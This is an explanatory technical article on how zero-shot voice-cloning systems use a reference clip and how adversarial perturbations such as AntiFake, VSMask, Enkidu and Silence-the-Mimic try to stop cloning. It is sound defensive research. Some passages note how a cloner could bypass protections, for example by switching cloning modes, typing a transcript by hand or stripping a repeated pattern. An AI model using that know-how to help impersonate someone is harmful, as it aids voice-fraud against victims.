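Models that work on spectrograms instead of codec tokens can also keep the clip in context. Voicebox, which Meta announced in 2023, and F5-TTS, an open-source model from 2024, are infilling models, which fill a masked stretch of a spectrogram from the audio around it. To clone a voice, the software places the clip's spectrogram next to an empty stretch and supplies the text for both. The model fills the empty stretch as though it were a missing part of the clip.

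A spectrogram contains much of the information that identifies a speaker, even though it usually leaves out phase, the timing of each frequency's wave. Zhou and colleagues scrambled either the phase or the strengths of the frequencies and left the other intact. Two speaker encoders kept 82% and 77% of their ability to tell same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs when the strengths were intact, but essentially none when only the phase was. The overall shape of the spectrum, which the vocal tract determines, also carried more information about the speaker's identity than pitch did.

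The infilling models generate by flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it towards a realistic spectrogram in small steps. The network has to learn which way to move at each point. During training, the software takes a real spectrogram $x_1$ and random noise $x_0$ of the same size, and mixes them:

$$w=(1-(1-\sigma_{\min})t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The number $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and says how far along the path the mixture is. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the real spectrogram plus a trace of noise, whose size is set by the small constant $\sigma_{\min}$. The direction from noise to speech is the rate at which $w$ changes with $t$:

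$$u=x_1-(1-\sigma_{\min})\,x_0$$

The masked flow-matching loss measures how well the network predicts this direction in the hidden stretch:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert m\odot\big(u-v_\theta(w,t,y,x_{\mathrm{ctx}})\big)\big\rVert^2,\qquad x_{\mathrm{ctx}}=(1-m)\odot x_1$$

The mask $m$ is 1 in the hidden stretch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so multiplying the real spectrogram by $1-m$ leaves the visible part, $x_{\mathrm{ctx}}$. The network $v_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the mixture, the value of $t$, the text $y$ and $x_{\mathrm{ctx}}$. The squared double bars add up the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over recordings, masks, noise and values of $t$. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, restate the Voicebox loss with $m$ in front of $u$ alone. The loss above has $m$ in front of the whole difference,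 so errors in the visible part don't count.

If we ignore $\sigma_{\min}$, and the noise in one cell of the spectrogram is −1 and the true value is 3, the mixture halfway along the path is 1 and the correct direction is 3 − (−1) = 4. Moving at that rate for the remaining half of the path adds 2 and arrives at 3. But the mixture alone doesn't determine the direction, because a 1 could also come from noise of 1 and a true value of 1, in which case the correct direction is 0. To predict the direction well, the network has to use the text and the visible frames to judge which true value is likely. The visible frames come from the same recording, so a network that picks up the voice from them makes smaller errors, just as in next-token prediction.

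When cloning a voice, the model takes its visible frames from the clip and can use them at every step from noise to speech. Kim and colleagues report that Voicebox can also generate speech from text without a clip, but the voice then varies with the starting noise. They base their unlearning method on this behaviour.

The two infilling models differ mainly in how they handle the text. Voicebox requires a phoneme label for each frame, so it uses a separate model to predict how long each phoneme should last. F5-TTS instead pads the text with filler symbols until it is as long as the spectrogram, and the network learns during training how the characters and frames line up.

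### What tokens and frames share, and what quantisation changes

VALL-E and the infilling models both represent the voice across hundreds of positions in the context, and no step reduces these to a single description of the speaker. Two clips with the same speaker embedding can therefore produce different clones. A clip's pauses, pronunciation and room sound can also influence the result, because each stays at its own place in the sequence.

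These models usually also need a transcript of the clip, so that the text covers both the clip and the new speech. This is a minor obstacle for a cloner, who can type out a few seconds of speech or run a speech recogniser. The cloner can also discard the original audio and keep only the tokens. The 1,800 tokens from three seconds of speech fit in about 2,250 bytes, so they are as easy to save and reuse as a speaker embedding.

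Quantisation makes codec models respond differently from infilling models to small changes in the recording. In an infilling model, a slight change to the recording slightly changes the spectrogram, and software can calculate the effect on the output. In a codec, a slight change either leaves the tokens the same or switches them abruptly. In the earlier example, raising the frame from 7.3 to 7.4 changes neither token. Lowering it from 6.1 to 5.9 changes the tokens from 3 and 1 to 2 and 4, because 6 lies halfway between two entries of the first codebook. The choice of the nearest entry has no useful slope, so a defender cannot use ordinary calculus to trace the effect of a small perturbation through it.

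Changing many of a clip's tokens is also not enough to change the cloned voice. In *Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs*, Zhao, Meng and colleagues marked speech with a watermark designed to be inaudible, then encoded it with an ordinary version of EnCodec. Only 33% of the tokens matched those of the unmarked recording. Yet an open-source version of VALL-E cloned the voice equally well from marked and unmarked clips. SIM was 0.88 for both, and WER was almost the same, probably because different combinations of tokens can stand for nearly the same sound. When they instead trained the codec to turn watermarked speech into silence, and trained VALL-E on that codec's tokens, a watermark lowered SIM from 0.85 to 0.74 and raised WER from 15% to 51%.

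## Which route do current systems use, and what happens when they use both?

Many recent systems use both routes. They often work in two stages. A language model predicts speech tokens from the text, then a second model turns the tokens into a detailed spectrogram. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this design a mainstream choice in industry. Either stage can use information from the reference clip, so one clip can enter the system at several points and in several forms.

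The usual ways of classifying systems don't show which route a model uses. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by how they generate sound, and groups VALL-E with Qwen3-TTS because both predict discrete tokens step by step. But VALL-E has no speaker encoder, while Qwen3-TTS has one and can clone a voice from its embedding alone.

### How CosyVoice uses a clip

*CosyVoice* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model of the same name from Alibaba. The software first turns the colleague's six-second clip into a sequence of speech tokens, a spectrogram, and a speaker embedding, which it gets from a ready-made speaker verification network.

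The speech tokens differ from EnCodec's. Du and colleagues split a speech recogniser's encoder in two and inserted a codebook of 4,096 entries between the halves. They then trained the recogniser to transcribe speech through this bottleneck. The training forces the tokens to preserve information that helps to recover the words, but it does not reward preserving the voice. Researchers call such tokens semantic.

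The language model receives the speaker embedding, the clip's transcript, the new sentence and the clip's tokens, in that order. It then continues from the clip's tokens, much as VALL-E does.

A flow-matching model, similar to Voicebox, then produces the spectrogram. Its network takes the inputs

$$v_\theta(w,t,\mu,x_{\mathrm{ctx}},e)$$

where $w$ is the mixture of noise and speech, and $t$ is the position on the path between them. The speech tokens $\mu$, from both the clip and the new sentence, take the place of the text in Voicebox. The clip's spectrogram is $x_{\mathrm{ctx}}$, and $e$ is the speaker embedding.

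Du and colleagues intended the language model to handle words and intonation, and the flow model to add timbre (the characteristic sound of the voice) and room acoustics. The embedding and the tokens enter both models, while the spectrogram enters only the flow model.

If the clip and the new sentence are in different languages, the software withholds the clip's transcript and tokens from the language model, so that the rhythm of one language doesn't carry over into the other. The language model then receives information about the clip only from the clip's embedding.

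### What CosyVoice 2 removed

*CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed the speaker embedding from the language model but kept it in the flow model. One reason was to prevent information leakage, because the first version took the embedding from the same recording whose tokens the language model was learning to predict, so it presumably contained information about those tokens. Jia and colleagues had a similar problem in 2018, when their clones sometimes mimicked the clip's intonation. The other reason was that the embedding also contained information about the language and manner of speaking, which made intonation less natural and cloning across languages worse.

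Removing the embedding from the language model reduced the error rate from 2.96% to 2.56% in Chinese, from 4.57% to 3.81% in English, and from 9.94% to 9.66% on a set of difficult sentences. SIM barely changed, going from 0.808 to 0.804 in Chinese, from 0.730 to 0.740 in English, and from 0.789 to 0.778 on the difficult sentences. Du and colleagues conclude that the flow model supplies most of the speaker's identity. However, the language model still had the clip's tokens, so the experiment shows only that it could do without the embedding.

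To check how much identity the tokens hold, they trained a classifier to recognise speakers from the tokeniser's internal signals. It learned to do so from the signals before quantisation but not from those after it, which they regard as proof that the tokeniser removes speaker information. That conclusion seems too strong. Zhou and colleagues identified speakers most of the time from simple counts of word-focused HuBERT tokens, so another classifier might succeed where this one failed.

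CosyVoice 2's tokens can carry much less information about a voice than EnCodec's. CosyVoice 2 uses 25 tokens a second, each with 6,561 possible values, which gives at most about 317 bits a second. The EnCodec tokens in VALL-E carry up to 6,000. *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) also describes the flow model as the main source of speaker identity in CosyVoice 2, and bases its method for controlling emotion on this division between the tokens and the flow model.

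Later systems have made the division less strict. For CosyVoice 3, Du and colleagues trained the tokeniser on emotion recognition and "speaker analysis" as well as transcription, which favours tokens that keep some information about the speaker. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, which builds on CosyVoice 2 and 3, gives its flow model the language model's internal signals instead of the tokens alone. Xiang and colleagues say that these signals preserve speaker characteristics better. The flow model also receives an embedding and the clip's spectrogram, so the voice could reach it in three ways.

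### Systems with an optional prompt

*MiniMax-Speech* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps a speaker embedding in its language model. A speaker encoder reduces the clip to one vector, which goes to both the language model and the flow model. The cloner can use this vector alone, which requires no transcript, or add the clip and its transcript as a prompt. MiniMax calls the first option "zero-shot" and the second "one-shot", although most papers call both zero-shot.

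MiniMax's and Alibaba's choices conflict less than they seem to, because the two companies used speaker encoders differently. Alibaba's CosyVoice used a ready-made encoder and computed the embedding from the same recording that the model had to reproduce. MiniMax trained its encoder together with the language model and always gave the encoder a different recording, because using the same one can leak its words through the embedding and make the speech worse.

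Qwen3-TTS also has an encoder trained together with its language model. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* that users can clone a voice from either a speaker embedding or a clip with its transcript. The sample code on Qwen's model page uses a clip with a transcript. The page for *Qwen3 TTS 12Hz 1.7B Vi*, an outside developer's adaptation of the model, documents the setting `x_vector_only_mode` for clips without a transcript. The word "only" suggests that the usual mode uses both the embedding and the clip's tokens, but Hu and colleagues don't say whether it does.

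The final decoder in the 12.5-frames-per-second version of Qwen3-TTS needs no speaker vector, so the language model has to put the voice into the tokens. The tokens can carry it, since each frame has 16 of them and speech rebuilt from them had a speaker similarity (SIM) of 0.95 with the original. In CosyVoice 2, the flow model adds most of the voice instead.

| System | Where the speaker embedding goes | Where the clip's own tokens or frames go |
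|---|---|---|
| YourTTS (2021) | Flow, vocoder and duration predictor | Nowhere |
| StyleTTS 2 (2023) | Network that samples a style, as a pair of vectors | Nowhere |
| VALL-E (2023) | No embedding | Both token models, as codec tokens |
| F5-TTS (2024) | No embedding | Infilling network, as a spectrogram |
| CosyVoice (2024) | Language model and flow model | Language model, as tokens; flow model, as tokens and a spectrogram |
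| CosyVoice 2 (2024) | Flow model | Language model, as tokens; flow model, as tokens and a spectrogram |
| MiniMax-Speech, no transcript (2025) | Language model and flow model | Nowhere |
| MiniMax-Speech, with transcript (2025) | Language model and flow model | Language model, as tokens; flow model, as continuous features |
| Qwen3-TTS 12Hz, embedding only (2026) | Language model | Nowhere |
| Qwen3-TTS 12Hz, with transcript (2026) | Not stated | Language model, as codec tokens |
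| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS (2026) | Flow model | Language model, as part of the prompt; flow model, as a spectrogram |

Every system in the table from 2025 and 2026 can use an embedding and can also keep the clip in context. The table covers only systems with published designs, and companies that sell cloning as a service may do something else.

### Between one vector and the whole clip

Some systems fit neither route neatly. For example, the encoder in XTTS, an open model from 2024, summarises the clip as a short set of vectors instead of one. The number of vectors stays the same however long the clip is, and the generator can use each of them separately. Together they can hold more detail than any one of them could alone, but they still don't record what happened at each moment of the clip. A defender can treat them as a larger speaker embedding and calculate how a change to the waveform would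 move them.

A summary of the speaker can also be a set of discrete tokens, often called global tokens because each one describes the whole clip. Spark-TTS (2025) uses them. Unlike a codec's tokens, they don't increase in number as the clip gets longer.

A model can make such tokens by rounding. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS does this for its ordinary speech tokens, reducing each slice of speech to ten numbers and rounding each number to one of three levels, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible tokens. If a model rounded its speaker summary in the same way, a small perturbation would either leave a token unchanged or switch it to a different one, as in a codec. But because a global token describes the whole clip, a single switch could affect the voice throughout the clone.

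### What the prompt adds to the embedding

MiniMax tested its system with and without the prompt. On English clips, adding the prompt raised SIM from 0.692 to 0.738 but raised WER from 1.65% to 1.90%. In Chinese, SIM rose from 0.783 to 0.799 and WER from 0.83% to 0.99%. With the prompt, SIM was slightly higher than for real recordings of the same speakers, which scored 0.730 in English and 0.750 in Chinese, perhaps for the same reasons as with YourTTS.

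The trade-off was larger when the clones spoke a foreign language. MiniMax cloned Chinese speakers' voices and had the clones read sentences in seven other languages. In every language, the prompt raised SIM, by 0.013 to 0.101, but also raised WER. In Finnish, which had the largest gain in SIM, WER rose from 4.5% to 8.1%. The test set has only two speakers per language, so the exact figures could easily change with other voices.

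Those tests compare an embedding with an embedding plus a prompt. MiniMax trained three models on part of its Chinese data to see what a prompt can do alone. One used the learned encoder, one used embeddings from a ready-made speaker verification network, and one used only the prompt.

| Speaker information given to the model | WER | SIM |
|---|---|---|
| Learned encoder | 1.252% | 0.730 |
| Learned encoder and prompt | 1.243% | 0.746 |
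| Ready-made embedding | 1.400% | 0.746 |
| Ready-made embedding and prompt | 1.704% | 0.744 |
| Prompt | 1.207% | 0.726 |

MiniMax says that relying on the prompt alone "significantly compromises SIM". The table hardly supports that, since all five SIM scores lie within 0.020 of one another. Differences this small can depend on which network measures them. When Du and colleagues compared CosyVoice 2 with F5-TTS on English clips, CosyVoice 2 scored 0.005 higher with one speaker verification network and 0.006 lower with another.

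It seems more likely that either route can carry nearly all of the similarity that SIM measures, provided the model has been trained to use that route. The ready-made embedding also came with more word errors than the learned one, which is consistent with Alibaba's decision to remove such an embedding from CosyVoice's language model.

An independent test of Qwen3-TTS found a larger difference between the routes. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) cloned voices from four kinds of English recording in both modes. In the results below, the clip was always a different utterance from the one the model had to speak. They scored each clone from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the real recording of the target sentence. Their speaker score combines several measures and can't be compared with SIM.

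| Recordings | Speaker, with transcript | Speaker, embedding only | Timing, with transcript | Timing, embedding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 80.2 | 61.5 | 33.2 | 42.4 |
| Meetings | 52.2 | 43.6 | 15.7 | 23.7 |
| Acted emotional dialogue | 32.9 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 37.2 |
| Air traffic control radio | 31.6 | 34.4 | 21.5 | 24.1 |

The prompt mode copied the voice much more closely than the embedding mode did with audiobook clips. Its advantage was smaller for meetings and disappeared for emotional dialogue and radio, where the clips were short or noisy. If the colleague's conference recording is clean, a cloner would probably do better with the prompt. The embedding would be a reasonable fallback for a poor recording.

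The timing scores seem to contradict Hu and colleagues, who say that the prompt mode preserves rhythm and intonation better. Both findings could be right, because Baroudi and colleagues compared each clone with how the speaker actually said the target sentence. A model that closely copies the rhythm of the prompt may get the rhythm of the target sentence wrong, which would lower its timing score.

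Baroudi and colleagues asked listeners to compare pairs of real and cloned meeting recordings. The listeners mistook the clone for the real recording in 35.6% of cases with the embedding alone and 27.0% with the prompt. The study had only three listeners, and Baroudi and colleagues consider the difference too small to show which method makes more convincing clones.

The prompt mode also depends on an accurate transcript. When Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word in the transcript and left the audio alone, the share of clones flagged for repeated or invented words rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. The share was 65% for three-word transcripts and below 20% for transcripts longer than eight words. They flagged clones by duration alone, which overestimates the true rate. The model sometimes spoke the false word, usually near the start of the new sentence.

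### Why disturbing one input may leave the other intact

When a system uses both routes, the earlier formula for the clone gains another input. Besides the text $t$ and the speaker embedding $e$, the generator receives the clip's tokens or frames, $p$:

$$y=G(t,e,p),\qquad e=E(x),\quad p=P(x)$$

Where $E$ and $P$ are both smooth, the effect of a small change to the clip is a sum of two parts:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial G}{\partial e}\cdot\frac{\partial E}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial G}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial x}$$

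A perturbation optimised against the encoder aims for a large change in $e$. It has no reason to produce a useful change in $p$.

Anyone can download the network that computes CosyVoice 2's embeddings. Suppose the colleague used it to perturb his recording until its embedding resembled a stranger's. If a cloner then ran the recording through CosyVoice 2, the flow model would receive an embedding like the stranger's and a spectrogram that still looked almost exactly like the colleague's speech. The clone might sound like the stranger, the colleague, or a mixture of the two.

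Training doesn't settle whether the embedding or the spectrogram has more influence, because the two always came from the same recording. There is some reason to expect the embedding to have more. Du and colleagues hid between 70% and 100% of each spectrogram during training, so the flow model sometimes had no visible frames and had to get the timbre mainly from the embedding. MiniMax likewise gave its flow model a prompt only some of the time. Models like these have been trained to work without the clip's frames, but have had little or no training in using the frames without a correct embedding.

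A direct test would give the model one person's embedding and another person's spectrogram, then measure whose voice the clone resembled. The MiniMax and Qwen3-TTS comparisons changed which inputs the model received, or which utterance the clip contained, but not the speaker of one input alone. The closest result described so far comes from *21Codec*, where swapping the embedding given to the decoder removed most of the original voice. But that codec's tokens were designed to carry less of the voice, so this result may not apply to a flow model with a full spectrogram in its context.

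A perturbation that changes the clip's tokens but barely changes its embedding has the reverse problem. With Qwen3-TTS, the cloner could switch to the embedding-only mode. The cloner could also get around a perturbation that makes a speech recogniser mishear the clip. The wrong transcript might spoil a short prompt, but the cloner could type the words by hand or use no transcript. The cloner can listen to the results of both modes and needs only one of them to work.

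A defender could still optimise a perturbation against both inputs, because the same altered file supplies the embedding and the prompt, although this may require a louder change. A perturbation meant only for the encoder could also happen to disturb the prompt's frames, or the conflict between the two inputs could produce bad speech. The benchmark results from Jin and colleagues are a reason not to assume that the route the defence didn't target will always produce a successful clone.

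Xiang and colleagues trained the flow model in Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS to produce clean speech in the right voice from degraded clips, including ones with added noise, echoes, codec artefacts and missing packets. They wanted it to cope with bad microphones and poor connections, but it may also have learned to ignore some protective perturbations. However, they did not train it on perturbations designed to change the speaker's identity, and these may be harder to ignore than ordinary noise.

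## How do perturbations aimed at a speaker encoder work?

To protect a clip on the embedding route, the defender looks for a small change that moves the clip's speaker embedding a long way. Call the clip $x$, the change $\delta$, the surrogate's encoder $E$ and the distance between two embeddings $D$. One version of the problem pushes the embedding away from the speaker:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(E(x+\delta),E(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every}\ i$$

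The bound $\varepsilon$ is the most that any one number in the clip may change. The other version takes a recording $y$ of a different person and pulls the embedding towards that person's, under the same bound:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(E(x+\delta),E(y)\big)-\lambda\,D\big(E(x+\delta),E(x)\big)$$

The second term still rewards distance from the original speaker, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

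Software solves either version in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which shows how the loss $L$ (the quantity to minimise) would respond to a slight rise in each number of the clip. It moves every number a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, then pulls back any change that exceeds the bound:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

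This procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Li and colleagues took 20 such steps, limiting the perturbation to 5% of the clip's peak amplitude. In their VITS system, the cosine similarity between the clip's embedding and the original one fell from 1 to 0.074, while its cosine similarity to the chosen stranger's embedding rose to 0.959. The clones also sounded more like the stranger. Their SIM with the stranger was 0.311, not far below the 0.370 between an ordinary clone and its own speaker.

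### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose an encoder computed a single score by multiplying each sample of the waveform by a weight and adding the results. The colleague's six-second clip has 144,000 samples, each between −1 and 1. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the perturbation can change each sample by at most 0.001.

The perturbation that raises the score most adds 0.001 to every sample with a positive weight and subtracts 0.001 from every sample with a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to the score, so all 144,000 add 1.44. If the speech samples are typically about 0.1 in size and unrelated to the weights, most of their contributions cancel, and the recording's own score is typically around 0.01 × 0.1 × √144,000, or 0.38. The perturbation is therefore a hundred times smaller than the speech but moves the score almost four times as far.

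Random noise of the same size cancels too, and typically moves the score by only 0.004. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found a similar contrast with a real model. With random noise of amplitude 0.15, 81.5% to 89.0% of clones still passed a speaker verification system, but none did with a PGD-optimised perturbation under a smaller bound of 0.10.

Real encoders aren't linear, so their effective weights change as the clip changes. The software therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

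### Perturbing the embedding or the output

These methods start with Attack-VC, which *Defending Your Voice* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents as the first known attempt to disrupt voice conversion in this way. A voice conversion model takes the words from one person's recording and the voice from another's. It needs no text, but it can use a speaker encoder as a text-to-speech model does.

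Huang and colleagues compared three objectives. One changed the clip's embedding, and another changed the spectrogram the model produced. The third, which they called feedback, put the converted speech back through the speaker encoder and changed the resulting embedding. They tested all three on AutoVC and on a model by Chou and colleagues that later papers call AdaIN-VC.

The feedback objective worked best on AdaIN-VC but less well on AutoVC, while the embedding objective worked well on both. The embedding objective was also faster, because the other two run the generator at every step. This made it the most attractive option, and the later methods in this section also optimise against an encoder.

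For a black-box test, Huang and colleagues trained surrogate models whose architecture matched or resembled that of the cloner's model. The test still assumes that the defender knows roughly which model the cloner uses. When the defender had the exact model, listeners were certain in 58% of votes that a defended AdaIN-VC clone was a different person, compared with 41% when the defender had a surrogate. For AutoVC the figures were 68% and 54%. But only about 27% of votes had judged AutoVC's undefended clones to be the same speaker, so there was little resemblance to remove.

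In 70% to 78% of votes for AdaIN-VC and 85% to 90% for AutoVC, listeners were certain that the protected recording still had the same speaker. But once the perturbation bound reached 0.1, the verification system increasingly failed to recognise the speaker in the protected recording itself.

### Away from the speaker, or towards someone else?

Researchers disagree about which version of the objective works better. When Wang, Guo and colleagues only pushed the embedding away, the clone became noisy but still sounded like the speaker. In *AntiFake*, Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023) found almost no difference between the two versions. Three verification systems rejected between 98.5% and 100% of clones with either one.

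AntiFake's version of pushing away may work better because it has a target distance. The optimisation rewards moving the embedding up to that distance, but adds very little reward for going further. Yu and colleagues added this limit because extreme embeddings made the generator produce silence or whistling, which would alert the cloner. AntiFake also gives more weight to the parts of a clip whose embeddings have moved least, because many encoders average across the clip and a few such parts could limit how far the average moves.

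In the version with a chosen speaker, AntiFake draws sentences by five people from a speech database and ranks the speakers by how far their embeddings are from the user's. The user also rates how different each voice sounds, and the software combines these ratings with the distances. After the optimisation, the user listens to a clone and can continue or start again if it still sounds too familiar. The user judges only the speaker's identity at this step. To limit noise, the software penalises changes most at the frequencies where human hearing is most sensitive, and also accounts for how loud the speech is.

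Listeners heard the chosen person's voice in only 13.6% of clones. But when the chosen person and the speaker were of different genders, 82.4% of clones took on the chosen person's gender. That may be enough to make a phone scam fail, since the colleague's sister would probably not believe that a woman's voice was his.

Yu and colleagues tested AntiFake on 600 clones from five models, all of which had fooled at least one verification system before protection. A network that predicts listeners' quality ratings gave the protected recordings 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, compared with an average of 3.45 for TIMIT, one of the speech collections they used. Each recording took about 197 seconds to protect on a high-end consumer graphics card.

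### Protecting speech as it is spoken

PGD is too slow for a phone call, and it needs the whole recording before it can start. VSMask instead uses a network to predict the perturbation in advance. The network repeatedly takes 1.25 seconds of speech and computes a perturbation for a 0.4-second stretch that starts 0.4 seconds later. No prediction is available for the first 1.65 seconds of the call, so VSMask covers them with a fixed perturbation, optimised to work on any opening words by that speaker.

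Wang, Guo and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the cloner's model. They tested AdaIN-VC, AutoVC and SV2TTS, which implements the 2018 system by Jia and colleagues. No clone of protected speech passed the verification system. Without protection, 86% to 93% of AdaIN-VC clones passed.

Wang, Guo and colleagues asked 25 listeners about the noise. In around 60% of answers, listeners called it inaudible or negligible, and in more than 90% they called it acceptable. But the perturbation reduced the verification system's accuracy on real speech from 98.8% to 68.5%, so a protected speaker might be locked out of a service that uses voice recognition. They suggest that phones could avoid this by cancelling the perturbation before processing the speech.

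A simpler approach is to learn one pattern per speaker and repeat it through every recording. Wang, Guo and colleagues tried this and rejected it. About 9% to 13% of clones still passed, and the researchers warned that a cloner could isolate the pattern from a pause in the speech and remove it.

*Enkidu* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) returned to the idea with a pattern that covers 120 columns of a spectrogram and is learned from about 70 recordings by one speaker. Training shifts the pattern at random and leaves out parts of it, so that its effect doesn't depend on where it falls in a recording. The surrogate is a speaker verification encoder, and the defender needs no access to any cloning model. Adding the finished pattern to a new recording takes well under a hundredth of the recording's playing time.

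Feng and colleagues tested six text-to-speech models, of which only YourTTS was designed for zero-shot cloning. On average across five verification systems, 71.7% of YourTTS clones failed to match the speaker's real voice, but the rate ranged from 31.0% to 96.6% depending on the system. All the recordings came from a single speaker, and the percentages correspond to a test set of only 29, so it is hard to know how well the pattern would work for other people.

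Feng and colleagues call the noise nearly imperceptible, but their own measurements suggest otherwise. A neural network's estimate of audio quality fell from 3.41 to 3.01 out of 5, and an automatic intelligibility score was 0.71 out of 1. At a quarter of the strength, intelligibility rose to 0.98, but the verification systems rejected only 10% to 41% of clones from one of the models. Speech recognition still transcribed every word of the protected recordings correctly. Protection mostly survived four general clean-up methods, including a noise filter, but Feng and colleagues did not test the attack that Wang, Guo and colleagues warned about.

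### A hard limit on what people can hear

AntiFake penalises audible perturbations, and someone has to set the weight of that penalty. The recording sounds bad if the weight is too low, but raising it too far weakens the protection. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) replaces the penalty with a limit based on masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide quieter ones close to it.

For each cell of the spectrogram, a model of hearing calculates a threshold below which a listener shouldn't notice the sound. Suppose a cell has a value of 1 and a threshold of 2 on the logarithmic scale that Xu uses. The perturbation may raise the value no higher than 2. If a cell is already audible at 3, the perturbation must keep it between 2.85 and 3.15. After each step, the software resets any value outside these limits to the nearest permitted one.

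Xu moved each clip's embedding towards the distant embedding of another speaker and compared the method with AntiFake and VoiceGuard, another method from 2023. Each method had access to the speaker encoder of the model it was defending against. Of the four models tested, GPT-SoVITS does text-to-speech and the other three do voice conversion. The table gives the share of clones that one verification system rejected, and the PESQ of the protected recordings.

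| Cloning model | Silence-the-Mimic, rejected | PESQ | AntiFake, rejected | PESQ | VoiceGuard, rejected | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 95.4% | 2.54 | 72.6% | 2.00 | 95.2% | 1.72 |
| FreeVC | 98.8% | 2.86 | 77.2% | 2.04 | 84.4% | 1.79 |
| QuickVC | 99.6% | 2.59 | 51.2% | 2.58 | 97.8% | 1.73 |
| TriAAN-VC | 65.6% | 2.36 | 67.2% | 2.03 | 67.6% | 1.97 |

Silence-the-Mimic took 80 steps and one to four seconds per recording, while AntiFake took 1,000 steps and 38 to 58 seconds. Silence-the-Mimic's advantage in the table depends partly on how Xu set AntiFake's penalty. With another setting, AntiFake caused at least 95% of clones from each of the four models to be rejected, but PESQ fell to between 1.07 and 1.22, which is very poor.

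A PESQ between 2.4 and 2.9 is a clear improvement on that, but it doesn't support the claim that the perturbation is imperceptible, and Xu did no listening test. The rejection rates also depend on the verification system. Another system rejected only 68.8% of the GPT-SoVITS clones.

Xu also tried pushing the embedding away from the original without choosing another speaker as a target. This protected about as well against GPT-SoVITS, FreeVC and QuickVC, but sound quality fell to a PESQ score of 2.22. But AntiFake's sound quality was slightly better when it only pushed the embedding away. The better choice probably depends on how a method limits the noise.

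TriAAN-VC was the hardest of the four models for Silence-the-Mimic. Its encoder produces a variable-length description of the speaker, whereas the methods so far have mostly targeted encoders that pool a clip into one vector.

### What if the cloner uses a different encoder?

All five methods assume that the cloner's model represents voices in much the same way as the surrogate. If that is only partly true, the perturbation has less effect. In the linear example, suppose the cloner's encoder also has weights of 0.01 and −0.01, but their signs match the surrogate's at only 60% of the samples. The perturbation pushes the cloner's score the wrong way at the other 40%, so the total change shrinks from 1.44 to 1.44 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.29. If the signs match at only half the samples, the perturbation has no more effect than random noise.

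Using several encoders as surrogates relaxes the assumption. If every good encoder learns the same underlying pattern of signs but matches it at only a random 80% of samples, any two encoders agree at 68%, and a perturbation made with one moves the other's score by 0.52. With three surrogates, the defender can follow the gradient of their summed scores, which amounts to a majority vote at each sample. The vote matches the underlying pattern about 90% of the time, and the resulting perturbation moves an unseen fourth encoder's score by 0.68.

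Each surrogate's score now moves by only 0.98 instead of 1.44, because a change that moves one surrogate's score in the intended direction sometimes works against another's. The defender needs a louder perturbation to move all the scores as far as before.

Yu and colleagues tested this by changing which encoders AntiFake used. SV2TTS uses GE2E, an encoder design by Wan and colleagues, and YourTTS uses H/ASP. AdaIN comes from voice conversion, and ViT is a transformer. The table shows the share of clones that no longer passed verification and the estimated quality of the protected recordings, out of 5.

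| Surrogate encoders | AdaptVC | SV2TTS | YourTTS | Tortoise | ElevenLabs | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 99.6% | 20.4% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% | 3.84 |
| GE2E | 4.8% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 3.77 |
| H/ASP | 5.6% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 13.6% | 3.80 |
| ViT | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 100% | 8.6% | 3.74 |
| AdaIN, GE2E, H/ASP | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 24.6% | 90.6% | 3.46 |
| GE2E, H/ASP, ViT | 74.8% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 92.0% | 3.50 |
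| All four | 99.4% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.7% | 3.37 |

Perturbations aimed at a single encoder protected one model almost completely and the others hardly at all. Aiming at all four encoders protected every model, but the high scores on the open models are weak evidence of transfer, because the ensemble seems to have contained each model's encoder or something very close to it. Leaving out the relevant encoder is a better test, and its results vary widely. Protection worked against only 24.6% of Tortoise clones when ViT was left out, but against 74.8% of AdaptVC clones when AdaIN was left out.

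ElevenLabs, a commercial service, was the only model whose design Yu and colleagues didn't know. Perturbations aimed at a single encoder worked against at most 16.8% of its clones, while those aimed at three encoders together worked against over 90%. This is the best evidence in the table that perturbations aimed at an ensemble alter features that other models also use.

It is also evidence about the service as it was in 2023. Xu repeated the test in 2026 with encoders from AdaIN-VC, SV2TTS and YourTTS. Verification systems rejected 81.8% of ElevenLabs clones made from clips protected by AntiFake, and 71.5% of those made from clips protected by Silence-the-Mimic. The PESQ scores were 1.22 for AntiFake and 2.47 for Silence-the-Mimic. Xu gives no rejection rate for clones of unprotected clips, so some of these clones might have been rejected even without protection.

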